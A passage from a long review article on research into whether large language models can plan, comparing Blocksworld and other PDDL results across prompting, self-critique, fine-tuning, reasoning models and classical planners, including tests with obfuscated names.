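| Gemini 1.5 Pro, obfuscated | 22.3 | 35.2 | 37.8 | 37.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, plain | 68.0 | 89.5 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, plain | 42.8 | 64.2 | – | – |

Gemini's success rate on the plain problems rose from about 50 per cent to almost 90 per cent without feedback from a validator. That is higher than the 78 per cent of people who had produced a valid plan in the Arizona group's test. The validator VAL did play a small part in preparing the critique prompt for these problems. Bohnet and colleagues developed the prompt's eight sample critiques from a single handwritten one, keeping only those whose verdicts agreed with VAL's.

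With the 16 examples alone, Gemini solved 134 of the 600 obfuscated problems, or 22 per cent. GPT-4's best result with a single answer had been about 10 per cent, when it was given the dictionary. Self-critique with voting raised Gemini's total to 227, but more than 60 per cent of its final plans were still wrong.

Replacing Gemini's verdicts with VAL's made no difference on the obfuscated set. Bad checking therefore can't explain Gemini's failures there, although it had ruined GPT-4's self-critique on these problems. Gemini mostly failed to produce a correct plan even after several rounds of accurate criticism.

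In one printed example, four objects form a single pile, and Gemini's ten-action plan fails at the last step because another object is already on top of the one that step needs. Gemini's critique correctly states that "overcome b4 b1" is impossible because "province b1" does not hold, but Gemini then returns exactly the same plan. Its next critique starts by checking "overcome b1 b4", which isn't in the plan. A simple repair would have been to take the whole pile apart and rebuild it from the bottom, which needs 12 actions.

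### Which instructions mattered

Bohnet and colleagues removed parts of the prompt one after another to find out what made the critique work. They used 1,000 separate problems with three to seven blocks, described in ordinary words. Each row below the second keeps all the cuts from the rows above it.

| Critique prompt | First plan (%) | Final plan (%) | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
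| Eight sample critiques, five votes | 57.1 | 84.6 | 14.0 |
| Eight sample critiques, no voting | 56.2 | 79.7 | 6.3 |
| No sample critiques | 55.7 | 79.5 | 6.1 |
| No domain rules | 56.0 | 74.4 | 5.8 |
| No three-step checking procedure | 55.2 | 64.0 | 4.1 |
| No instruction to verify each action | 56.1 | 57.5 | 3.4 |

Removing the sample critiques barely changed the score, but then removing the checking procedure lowered it by ten points. Removing the demand to verify each action as well eliminated nearly all the remaining gain. That last prompt still asked Gemini to evaluate the plan carefully and to verify it "as chain-of-thought", so a general request for reasoning was not enough to keep the gain. Because each cut was made on top of the earlier ones, the table doesn't show how much the demand to verify each action would add to an otherwise complete prompt.

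Every problem takes at least two calls, one for a plan and one for a critique, and the weakest prompt averaged only 3.4. This suggests that Gemini approved most of its wrong plans within the first few rounds. With an explicit procedure, it found more errors and so had more chances to correct them. Extra attempts alone can't explain the gain, because Gemini also had to recognise when to stop.

The checking procedure is not specific to blocks. The same prompt, without sample critiques, raised Gemini's score from 60.7 to 93.2 per cent on Logistics problems with up to two packages, and from 18.9 to 32.8 per cent on harder ones with up to eight. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model, improved modestly on Logistics and not at all on Blocksworld, so the procedure seems to need a fairly capable model.

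### Comparing the new scores with the old ones

DeepMind changed the notation, the number of examples and the models at once. In an appendix, Bohnet and colleagues separate some of these changes by also running Gemini on the plain problems with the Arizona group's one-example prompts and critique templates.

| Gemini 1.5 Pro, plain problems | First plan (%) | After self-critique (%) |
|---|---|---|
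| One example, English | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| One example, English, chain of thought | 20.3 | 29.7 |
| One example, PDDL | 40.3 | 47.3 |
| One example, PDDL, chain of thought | 39.2 | 65.0 |
| 16 examples, PDDL, DeepMind's critique prompt | 49.8 | 85.5 |

Self-critique barely helped Gemini with the critics' prompt. The first-plan score of 18.5 per cent is close to the 101 of 600 (16.8 per cent) that the Arizona group had recorded for this model. The old measurement therefore fairly reflected what that prompt could get out of Gemini, but it underestimated what Gemini could do. Switching to PDDL doubled the score, and the chain-of-thought wording more than tripled the gain from self-critique in PDDL.

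GPT-4 did far better on the plain problems in English than in PDDL, so PDDL is not the better notation for every model. A benchmark that uses a single notation will underrate some models.

The obfuscated problems have no such breakdown because a safety filter blocked Gemini's answers in the Arizona group's test, leaving no score for the old prompt to compare with the 22.3 per cent. The notation, the extra examples or the model itself could account for most of the difference from GPT-4's results.

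The obfuscation looks the same, since the appendix shows the misleading words that Valmeekam and colleagues used, with the same meanings. It is less clear whether the test problems are the same, because one passage in the DeepMind paper describes a newly obfuscated dataset modelled on PlanBench's and another describes PlanBench's own 600 problems. The vocabulary had also been public for more than a year by October 2024, so the models may have seen it in training, a possibility that new words would have ruled out. Bohnet and colleagues mention "impressive results" with a second, non-specific vocabulary but give no figures.

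### More examples and worked searches

The 16 examples came out of earlier work on many-shot prompts. In a 2024 study, Bohnet and colleagues gave models up to several hundred solved problems at a time. On Blocksworld problems with three to seven blocks, GPT-4 Turbo solved close to none with one example and 43 per cent with 200, so a tester who stopped at one example would have concluded that it had almost no ability to solve them. Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 35 per cent with one example to 48 per cent with 40, and further examples either didn't help or made it worse.

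Bohnet and colleagues found that prompts with a single example also needed careful wording, whereas prompts with more examples were more robust. For instance, Gemini did better when "My plan is as follows" became "Your plan as plain text without formatting". *Thinking Forward and Backward* (2024) reports that models following the example in PlanBench's original prompt often got the initial arrangement of blocks wrong, so they could fail even if they reasoned well from there.

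Sel, Jia and Jin (2025), in *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them*, got GPT-4 to 82 per cent on plain Blocksworld with one prompt and one answer. Their prompt, AoT+, is named after an earlier technique, Algorithm of Thoughts (AoT). Its examples are worked searches, including dead ends. The writer tries an action, notices that a block is in the way, writes "Backtracking..." and tries another route. After every action or two, the writer restates where all the blocks are.

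| Plain Blocksworld (% solved) | Chain of thought | AoT | AoT+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35 | 45 | 82 |
| GPT-4o | 34 | 43 | 73 |
| Claude | 43 | 66 | 82 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4 | 25 | 46 |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 25 | 35 | 77 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 6 | 17 | 52 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 4 | 3 | 5 |

Most of the improvement came from restating the blocks' positions. Adding these restatements to the older technique raised GPT-4's score from 45 to 84 per cent. GPT-4 scored 44 per cent when random wrong turns replaced the human hints about where to search, with each example still ending in a correct solution. The benefit of restating positions fits the Arizona group's finding that GPT-4 was bad at predicting the state after a series of actions. If a model fails to track the blocks, it can use the positions that the prompt made it write down.

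Some of these gains look larger than they are because they are measured against low chain-of-thought scores. LLaMA 3.1 405B solved 376 of 600 problems (63 per cent) in the Arizona group's test with no example. If the two sets of problems are similar, AoT+ added about 14 points to LLaMA's best earlier score, not 52. Gemini's 4 per cent is also well below the 17 per cent that the Arizona group got with a bare example. GPT-4's 35 per cent matches the earlier results, so its rise to 82 is more convincing.

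The prompt also contains a method for solving the problems. Five of its six examples follow the procedure of the "universal algorithm" prompt from *Chain of Thoughtlessness*, which starts by putting every block on the table. Neither study ran the most obvious experiment that the Arizona group had left undone, which was to spell out this procedure in a prompt for obfuscated problems. Sel and colleagues did not test obfuscated problems, and DeepMind's obfuscated prompt did not spell out the procedure.

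Sel and colleagues also tried ordinary self-critique, which raised GPT-4's score only from 35 to 39 per cent. Mistakes in their printed prompts may partly explain the small gain. The plan in the first solved example belongs to a different problem, and the first sample critique rejects a valid plan because of an action the plan doesn't include. A reader who saw only the score could easily take it as more evidence that self-critique doesn't work.

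### Fine-tuning

The Arizona group's early attempt to fine-tune GPT-3 did not change its view that such models can't plan. Later groups got near-perfect scores from much smaller models, as long as the test problems resembled the training problems.

In a 2024 study, Bohnet and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 1.0 S on optimal plans from the planner Fast Downward for about 25,500 Blocksworld problems. Before fine-tuning, the model solved 3.7 per cent of problems with three to seven blocks when given one example, and 12.4 per cent when given 70. Afterwards it solved 96.3 per cent. It also solved 81.6 per cent of problems with eight or nine blocks, which were larger than any in the training set, but only 34.2 per cent of a set with 8 to 20 blocks.

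They noticed that the fine-tuned model had linked its choice of action to the step number, and they blamed a bias in the training data. But this link follows from the rules of Blocksworld. A hand that starts empty must take a block on every odd step and release it on every even one, so any model that learns to write legal plans will show the same pattern. Bohnet and colleagues listed renamed actions as a kind of generalisation worth testing but did not test it.

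Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (*Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, 2024) fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 4,000 problems from each of eight domains. The problems used ordinary words and had plans of 3 to 16 actions. Each test set had 200 problems per domain.

| Test problems | Valid plans (%) | Plans with only legal actions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, familiar plan lengths | 98.5 | 98.5 |
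| Blocksworld, plans of 17 to 32 actions | 13.5 | 23.5 |
| Two domains absent from training | 0 | 35 and 1 |
| Obfuscated Blocksworld and Logistics | 0 | 0 |

On the obfuscated problems, the model often repeated actions from its training domains that had nothing to do with the prompt. Shuffling the order of the rules during training, adding written reasoning and training the model to correct mistakes all left the score at zero. Reinforcement learning also left it at zero, but raised the share of valid plans in the two unfamiliar domains from 0 to 12.5 per cent. It rewarded valid plans, and rewarded invalid ones according to the length of the longest stretch they shared with a reference plan.

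Shuffling and written reasoning together made every plan in the unfamiliar domains legal, but none reached the goal, so the model had learned to follow new rules without learning to use them to plan successfully. The versions trained to correct mistakes could reliably spot a wrong step but did not find the right one, much like Gemini on the obfuscated set.

The score of zero is weak evidence of what Qwen2-7B could do before fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues don't report how the untuned model did on these problems, and fine-tuning can hide an existing ability. Thousands of examples with the same few action names may have taught the model to ignore unfamiliar names.

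*Teaching LLMs to Plan* (Verma, La et al., 2025) reports a very different result for obfuscated Blocksworld. The model is first trained on correct and incorrect plans, with explanations of why each action is or isn't legal. In a second phase, it writes plans as sequences of state, action and next state. The plan validator VAL checks every step, and its feedback is used for further training. The model gets no feedback during the test. On 100 obfuscated problems, Llama-3-8B's success rate rose from 1 to 64 per cent and GPT-4's from 3 to 59. On plain problems, they reached 94 and 91 per cent respectively.

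On the obfuscated problems, Llama-3-8B reached 64 per cent with both phases, 32 per cent with the first alone and 17 per cent with the second alone. When the feedback covered only whether each action was valid, and not why, the score with both phases fell to 49 per cent. The GPT-4 figures are harder to interpret because the method uses its own training objectives, which normally require access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and OpenAI has not released GPT-4's. The paper says only that limited access constrained these experiments.

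The gap between 64 per cent and zero probably depends on what the models saw in training. Huang's team kept obfuscated problems out of the training set. Verma and colleagues describe their test domains as unseen, but they built the training data with PlanBench's generators, and the main text doesn't name the training domains. If the training data included obfuscated problems, the result shows that a small model can learn that domain from examples. If it didn't, the result is much stronger evidence of a general planning skill.

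### Revealing an ability or creating one

Elicitation may reveal a skill the model already has, by specifying in the prompt what to do or how to present the answer. Examples and training may also teach the model a skill it lacked. A later success shows that the earlier prompt caused the failure only if the model already had the skill.

DeepMind's checking procedure is the clearest case of a prompt revealing an ability the model already had. Gemini has to check each action against the rules but gets no hint about which action to choose, and the procedure worked almost as well without sample critiques as with them. Training Gemini 1.0 S on 25,500 problems is closest to teaching a new ability, since the model had reached only 12.4 per cent with 70 examples. The AoT+ prompt does some of each. Restating the positions helps the model use abilities it already has, but the prompt also teaches it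 a Blocksworld method, which is to clear the table first.

It is harder to tell what Gemini's 16 examples contributed, especially on the obfuscated set. The prompt already stated all the rules, so the examples added no facts about the domain, but they may have shown Gemini a way of solving the problems as well as the right format. A simple control would replace the solutions with legal plans that don't reach their goals. If the score rose as much, the examples had conveyed only the format and vocabulary. None of these studies ran this control. The random wrong turns in AoT+ come closest, but those examples all still ended with a correct solution.

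Another test is transfer to different problems. A model that already had a general ability to plan should improve on longer and renamed problems once training has shown it what the task is. Qwen2-7B's fall from 98.5 to 13.5 per cent on longer plans suggests that it had mainly learned to produce plans like those in its training data, though part of the fall may have come from a habit of writing short plans. Huang and colleagues gave their models the first 15 actions of each long plan, so that the remainder was a familiar length. The version trained with written reasoning then completed 54.2 per cent of the plans correctly, up from 23.8, though some of that gain must have come from having fewer actions left to plan.

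The AoT+ prompt brought LLaMA 3.1 405B to 77 per cent but left the 8B version at 5, so the large model must have had some ability that the prompt didn't supply. This could be skill at planning or at learning from examples. After Verma's training, by contrast, Llama-3-8B did slightly better than the much larger GPT-4, so the training probably supplied most of what both models then used.

A tester could also look for the ability before fine-tuning by sampling many plans from the original model and checking them with a validator. If far more of the plans are correct than chance would predict, fine-tuning may mostly make correct plans more frequent. If not, fine-tuning more likely taught the model the ability, though a bad prompt could also explain the lack of correct plans.

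If fine-tuning taught Llama-3-8B to plan, its success refutes the claim that no language model can plan, but the model may still have been unable to plan before fine-tuning. Gemini's 89.3 per cent on plain Blocksworld is stronger evidence against the critics, because nobody changed the model's weights.

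## What changed when models were trained to reason?

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Reasoning models write out states or check their steps by default, which earlier models did mainly when prompted to. OpenAI hid o1-preview's reasoning from users. Within about a week, Valmeekam and colleagues tested the model on the 600 Blocksworld problems, with no solved example in the prompt. It solved 97.8 per cent of the plain problems, 52.8 per cent of the ones with misleading words, and 37.3 per cent of a new set with random strings. With the group's standard prompts, no earlier model had passed 63 per cent on the plain set or 5 per cent on the set with misleading words.

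The journal version of the study, *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2025), added DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model whose weights the Chinese company DeepSeek had published. The group's code page, *LLMs and Planning*, lists the scores, all from prompts without a solved example.

| Blocksworld problems (% solved) | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o1-preview | DeepSeek R1 |
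|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 plain | 35.5 | 56.6 | 97.8 | 99.1 |
| 600 with misleading words | 0 | 19.1 | 52.8 | 43.3 |
| 600 with random strings | – | 3.5 | 37.3 | 25.8 |
| 110 larger, plain | – | 10 | 23.6 | 53.6 |

The group made the random-string set in case o1-preview's training data included the published misleading words. But the new prompts also stated the rules and the problem in PDDL, so the fall from 52.8 to 37.3 per cent combines the effects of the names and the format.

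The marking had also become slightly more lenient. o1-preview did not always keep to the required format, so the group had GPT-4o-mini convert its answers into PDDL before validation. This change can hardly explain a rise from zero to 317 solved problems on the set with misleading words.

Prompts still affected the results. When the group added a solved example to the problems with misleading words, o1-preview's score fell from 317 to 247, whereas every earlier model that solved any of these problems had done better with the example. *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024) reports a pattern that may explain why. When R1 got stuck on a plan, its reasoning often turned to imitating the example output in the prompt. The same study found that R1 did well with changed wording when it only had to translate a problem into PDDL for a planner to solve, so its trouble with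 renamed problems seems to lie more in finding the plan than in understanding the rules.

### Larger problems and impossible ones

The 110 larger problems have 6 to 20 blocks and need 20 to 40 actions. o1-preview solved 26 of them, mostly ones that needed fewer than 28 actions. Valmeekam and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had capped the hidden reasoning, because its length levelled off as the problems got harder, and they acknowledged that a cap could have lowered the scores. R1 solved more than twice as many of the larger problems as o1-preview but fewer of the renamed ones, so a model that handles longer problems better does not necessarily handle unfamiliar names better.

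Success on Blocksworld did not carry over to every domain either. *On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI's o1 Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview on ten problems in each of six domains. The model solved all ten in both Blocksworld and Tyreworld, nine in Grippers, where robots carry balls between rooms, and none in the other three. In Barman, where a two-handed robot mixes cocktails, every plan broke a rule. In Floortile, where robots paint patterns on a grid, three plans broke a rule and the other seven failed to reach the goal.

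Planning also includes recognising that a problem has no solution. To test this, Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 Blocksworld problems unsolvable by adding one more "on" fact to each goal. For example, if a goal already requires A on B and B on C, adding C on A makes it impossible. o1-preview correctly identified 27 of the 100 problems as unsolvable. It returned an empty plan without explanation for 19 and a full plan that could not work for the other 54. The group counted the empty plans as wrong because an empty plan is correct only when the goal is already met. Accepting all 19 would have raised the number of correct answers to only 46.

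Earlier models had almost never called a problem impossible, so 27 per cent was progress, but o1-preview also made a new kind of error by calling solvable problems impossible. On the random-string set, it did this for 11.5 per cent of the solvable problems and recognised only 16 per cent of the impossible ones.

### Reasoning models against competition planners

PlanBench's standard problems have at most five blocks, and o1-preview and R1 had solved nearly all of the plain set. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) describes a much harder test based on eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs. The test has 45 new tasks in each domain, 360 in all, generated to reduce the risk that a model had seen them in training. The Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, and some plans have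 more than 1,000 steps.

Each model had one attempt at each task and no tools, so it could not write a search program and run it. The prompt contained the PDDL files for the domain and the task, two solved examples from other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. The validator VAL checked the plans, and any valid plan counted, however long. Three classical planners, LAMA, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, attempted the same tasks on a single processor core, with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. LAMA is a common baseline in this research, and the other two had each won a track of the 2023 competition.

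Corrêa and colleagues then replaced every name of an action, fact or object with a random string and ran the tests again.

| Tasks solved, of 360 | Standard | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
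| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 68 per cent of the standard tasks and 64 per cent of the obfuscated ones. It recognised some of the domains behind the random strings, but the drop was just as small in the domains it did not recognise.

The comparison with the planners looks different domain by domain.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5, standard | GPT-5, obfuscated | Gemini 3.1 Pro, standard | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated |
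|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (sandwiches for children with allergies) | 23 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (painting a grid) | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (an elevator) | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 31 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collecting tools) | 30 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
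| Transport (deliveries) | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |

The models did best where a plan repeats a simple pattern, as in Childsnack and Spanner. In Rovers, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about half as many tasks as Scorpion Maidu. A different set of eight domains could have reversed the ranking. Someone who picked the best of the three planners for each domain would have solved 253 tasks, more than any of the models.

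Scores seem to vary by several tasks per domain from one run to the next. Gemini 3 Pro solved 35 standard Blocksworld tasks and 39 obfuscated ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 31 standard Spanner tasks and 41 obfuscated ones, although the random names used for obfuscation can hardly have made the tasks easier. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks over Scorpion Maidu is therefore too small to establish that it plans better, but it is roughly level with programs that specialists have refined for years.

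The models also produced valid plans of more than 200 steps, including a 1,729-step Miconic plan from GPT-5. On Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the goal from the bottom up. The Arizona group had written out this procedure for GPT-4 in its "universal algorithm" prompt, but Gemini's prompt did not include it.

Corrêa and colleagues think that reasoning training probably explains the jump from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. That is plausible, but their prompt may have exaggerated the gap. They told every model to "Provide only the plan for the given instance." GPT-5 could reason before writing the plan, but GPT-4.1 has no separate reasoning stage and had to start writing immediately. Its scores of 20 and 0 are fair measurements of how it performs under that constraint, but it could well score higher if prompted to track the state.

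Reasoning models still had trouble with simpler questions about planning. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel et al., 2026) broke planning into component questions, such as which actions are possible in a given state, and nearly all the models tested scored below 65 per cent. A model with such a score could still write long valid plans, because a planner needs only one useful legal action at each step, not a list of them all.

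### GPT-5.4 with and without a planner

A newer model can still look incapable of planning. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on four PlanBench sets. Each model worked alone and then inside a scaffold, a program that coordinates calls to the model and other software. In the scaffold, the model translated the problem into PDDL, and a classical planner searched for a plan. The model then had up to four rounds to correct the PDDL, using error messages from the planner and a validator. The scores are averages over three runs of 50 problems each.

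| PlanBench set (% solved) | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 in scaffold | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash in scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Logistics | 49.3 | 100 | 96.8 | 97.5 |
| Obfuscated Blocksworld | 33.3 | 100 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| Obfuscated Logistics | 7.3 | 100 | 97.5 | 97.3 |

The scaffold's perfect scores show that GPT-5.4 could correctly translate the obfuscated problems into a formal description, which rules out misreading as the main cause of its failures. The scores aren't evidence that GPT-5.4 can plan, because the classical planner did the searching.

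GPT-5.4 scored surprisingly low on its own, averaging 27.8 per cent across the same four sets, while GPT-5-mini, an older and smaller model, averaged 76.6 per cent. OpenAI lets developers choose how much some of its models reason before answering, and GPT-5.4 may have reasoned little or not at all, which could explain the gap. If so, its 33.3 per cent on obfuscated Blocksworld doesn't measure how well it plans when it reasons more.

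The marking is a weakness of the study. La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5-mini compare each plan with a reference answer. When it marked the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the score on obfuscated Blocksworld varied by up to 6 points. Such a judge can also reject a valid plan that differs from the reference. But Gemini 3 Flash scored about 97 per cent under the same judge, so bad marking probably does not explain most of GPT-5.4's failures. Testing only GPT-5.4 might have suggested that frontier models still could not plan, even though a cheaper model from Google was solving nearly all the problems.

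### Models from the second half of 2026

For the newest models, the closest evidence comes from tests other than classical planning. *BANGLAPLAN* (2026) is a set of planning and decision problems in Bangla whose answers must satisfy a list of constraints. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol got 98.7 per cent exactly right, GPT-6 Luna 85.1 per cent, and Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning on 80.3 per cent. No configuration that answered without reasoning first got above 30.9 per cent, and most did worse than a program that always answers "infeasible". So the gap between reasoning and answering directly was still there in October 2026, in a different language and on a different kind of planning.

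*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, on controlling robots, mostly in simulation. The model matched or beat the best published results on most of the 12 benchmarks, but it had difficulty keeping track of progress over many subtasks. On one set of precise two-handed tasks, its success rate roughly tripled when the testers allowed ten times the usual number of steps, because it could notice failed actions and try again. A limit on steps can therefore hide an ability much as a bad prompt can.

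### Cost and guarantees

Classical planners are still much cheaper and faster than reasoning models. o1-preview cost $42.12 per 100 problems, against $1.80 for GPT-4, and the Arizona group spent $1,897.55 in less than a week. On plain problems o1-preview took an average of 40 seconds, about 150 times as long as the planner Fast Downward, which ran on a personal computer at almost no cost. With random strings, o1-preview's average rose to 111 seconds, while Fast Downward's did not change.

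Prices have changed since 2024, but the models still need much more hardware than planners do. According to Corrêa and colleagues, R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory, while they gave each planner 8 GiB of ordinary memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning for obfuscated tasks than for standard ones, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens (fragments of text).

Classical planners also fail differently. When Scorpion Maidu cannot solve a task within its limits, it returns no plan, whereas a language model may return an invalid plan that looks valid. A validator can catch the invalid plan with little computation, but it cannot supply a correct one. Some classical planners can also guarantee that their plan is the shortest possible. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3.0 frequently reached the shortest possible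 length on Blocksworld, but the model's answers do not prove that no shorter plan exists.

A classical planner is usually the sensible choice for someone who already has a PDDL description, but that has no bearing on whether the models can plan.

### Three versions of "language models cannot plan"

People have used this sentence for claims of very different scope, and reasoning models refute only the broadest of them.

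The narrowest claim is about what particular models could do, such as GPT-4 in 2023. Further work on GPT-4 can overturn this claim, even though Gemini 3.1 Pro's success does not affect it. On plain Blocksworld, the AoT+ prompt did overturn it by raising GPT-4's accuracy to 82 per cent. On obfuscated problems, no prompt that researchers tried raised GPT-4's accuracy much above 10 per cent when it gave a single answer, so the claim still stands for that model, those problems and those prompts.

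Gemini 1.5 Pro had no reasoning training, yet it solved 227 of 600 obfuscated problems with self-critique and nearly 90 per cent of the plain ones. This disproves the broad claim that models cannot plan without such training. The evidence much better supports the claim that they plan erratically without it and break down when the problems are long or the names unfamiliar. GPT-4.1 solved none of 360 obfuscated tasks, which fits this pattern, as do the direct answers on *BANGLAPLAN*. But GPT-4.1 had only one prompt and one attempt per task, so its scores don't establish the limit of its ability.

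The broadest claim, that language models as such cannot plan, is false. Without tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about as many competition tasks as the best planner, and it solved only 14 fewer when the names in the tasks were random.

R1 is hard to separate from earlier language models. It is the same general type of neural network, and it also writes its reasoning and its plan one token at a time. It differs in its training and in how much it writes. Defining "language model" to exclude R1 for those reasons would save the broad claim only by leaving out the systems that succeed. Valmeekam and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2024, when they described earlier models as approximate retrievers of what they had read and o1 as an approximate reasoner, "fundamentally different in nature from previous LLMs". This was a reasonable guess at the time, since OpenAI had disclosed little about o1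 and it might have run some kind of search that users couldn't see.

The unrestricted claim still appears in the literature. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, October 2026) begins by stating that language models "perform poorly on classical planning", and cites earlier work in which frontier models solved fewer than 3 per cent of standard problems. That may have been accurate for the models in the earlier work, but it does not describe Gemini 3.1 Pro.

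Kambhampati's group has also questioned whether the text that these models write before answering counts as reasoning. The group presented a paper at a major machine learning conference that urged researchers to stop describing this text as thinking (Quanta Magazine, 2026). The magazine also described work in which removing half of the text barely affected a model's performance. If the group is right, the text is a poor guide to how a model finds its plans, even though the plans still pass the validator.

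### A new ability or a more reliable one?

Reasoning training may have given models an ability to plan that they lacked, or it may have made an unreliable ability dependable. In the second case, the failures of 2022 to 2024 hid an ability that models already had.

Small improvements at each step can produce what looks like a new ability. As with GPT-4's towers of blocks, a model that gets each action right with probability p completes a plan of n actions with probability pⁿ.

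| Accuracy per action | Plan of 16 actions | Plan of 200 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 44% | 0.004% |
| 99% | 85% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 82% |

If a model went from one slip in 20 actions to one in 1,000, its PlanBench results would go from mediocre to nearly perfect, and on long tasks it would appear to have gained an ability to plan that it completely lacked before. A model can reduce its slips by checking and correcting its own work, which Gemini 1.5 Pro could already do on plain Blocksworld when a prompt gave it a procedure.

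The comparison at equal cost supports the same conclusion. In the journal version of their study, Valmeekam and colleagues found that other ways of using extra computation could match o1 when they spent the same amount on each. Where such a method includes an outside validator, the validator accounts for some of its success. Simply repeating the attempt was not enough, however. One o1-preview answer cost about as much as 23 GPT-4 answers. In the group's earlier experiment, 25 tries with a validator choosing among them solved 72 of 100 plain problems and 14 of 100 obfuscated ones. o1-preview did far better on both kinds with a single answer and no validator.

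The renamed problems are the best evidence that training added to the models' ability. Without an example, GPT-4o solved none of the 600 problems with misleading words, while o1-preview solved 317. The Arizona group guessed that o1-preview was built on a version of GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was told to give only the actions, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of writing out the reasoning. A fairer comparison would let GPT-4o write as much text as o1-preview and prompt it to track the state.

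R1 allows a more direct test, because DeepSeek also published the base model it trained R1 from. A researcher could sample a thousand plans per obfuscated problem from the base model and check them with VAL. If the plans were valid far more often than chance predicts, R1's training had at least partly made an existing ability more reliable.

When a model starts completing long plans, it is hard to tell whether it has gained a new ability or become more reliable at using one it already had. A model that knows the right method but makes an error in one of every 20 actions on average would complete a 200-action plan about once in 28,500 attempts. Testers are unlikely to sample that often, and users could not wait that long for a success.

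## What does a failure on problems with altered names show?

Without an example, GPT-4o solved about a third of the 600 plain Blocksworld problems and none of the same problems when misleading words replaced the original names. Longer plans give a model more chances to make a mistake, but length can't explain this difference because the new names don't make the plans longer. The critics say GPT-4o had been recalling familiar text about blocks. The rival explanation is that the new names gave it a second task that interfered with the planning.

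### The critics' inference

Renaming leaves the states, legal actions and solutions unchanged. Critics argue that a planner uses only these, so its score should stay the same. Because the models' scores collapse, the critics conclude that the models must have relied on something tied to the names, most likely descriptions of block-stacking in their training text.

Valmeekam and colleagues describe the renamed problems as "semantically identical but syntactically obfuscated". *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* compares them to the wug test, in which the psychologist Jean Berko showed children an invented creature, a wug, and asked what two of them would be called. A child who answers "wugs" can't have remembered the plural, so the child must know the rule for forming it.

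A wrong answer on the wug test proves much less than a right one, because the child may be shy or may have misheard. "Wug" is also an easy word with no other meaning. The deceptive version of Blocksworld uses words that already have other meanings, so it is more like asking for the plural of a creature called "geese".

Obadinma and Zhu (2026) defend the test in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*. If two models score equally well on ordinary problems, but one tracks the state and the other relies on word associations, only a test with altered names will distinguish them. The difference also matters in practice, since software often labels its functions and records with arbitrary codes. They don't think planning should be judged entirely apart from the meaning of words, and they present renaming as a supplement to ordinary tests.

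The critics' argument is weakest where it claims that altering names shouldn't change a planner's score. That is true of Fast Downward, which only matches symbols, but it may not be true of a system that can plan and also has to read the problem.

### Renaming as a second task

To solve an obfuscated problem, a model has to learn four new action names and five new fact names from the prompt and apply them at every step. In plain Blocksworld, a hand obviously can't lift a block with another block on top. In the deceptive version, the model has to look up that "feast" requires "province", "harmony" and the right "craves" fact, while ignoring what those words usually mean. With random strings, it also has to copy 16 meaningless characters without error.

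Occasional slips can't explain GPT-4o's score of zero, although even a small loss of accuracy per action would spoil many complete plans. Some of the 600 problems need only two actions, and a model that got 85 per cent of its actions right would solve 72 per cent of those. GPT-4o must have been making a more systematic mistake, such as misreading the rules or not using them.

The two readings make different predictions, except about translation.

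| | If the model recalls familiar text | If renaming adds a second task |
|---|---|---|
| Which names do harm | All unfamiliar names, about equally | Mainly names that mislead or are hard to tell apart |
| Typical errors | Familiar actions that don't belong in the problem | The problem's own actions, used at the wrong time |
| More reasoning | Helps little | Narrows the gap |
| Altered names in a domain the model doesn't recognise | Collapse | Moderate loss |
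| Translation back into ordinary words | Recovery | Recovery |

A model could also do both, recalling what it can and working out the rest.

### What people can do

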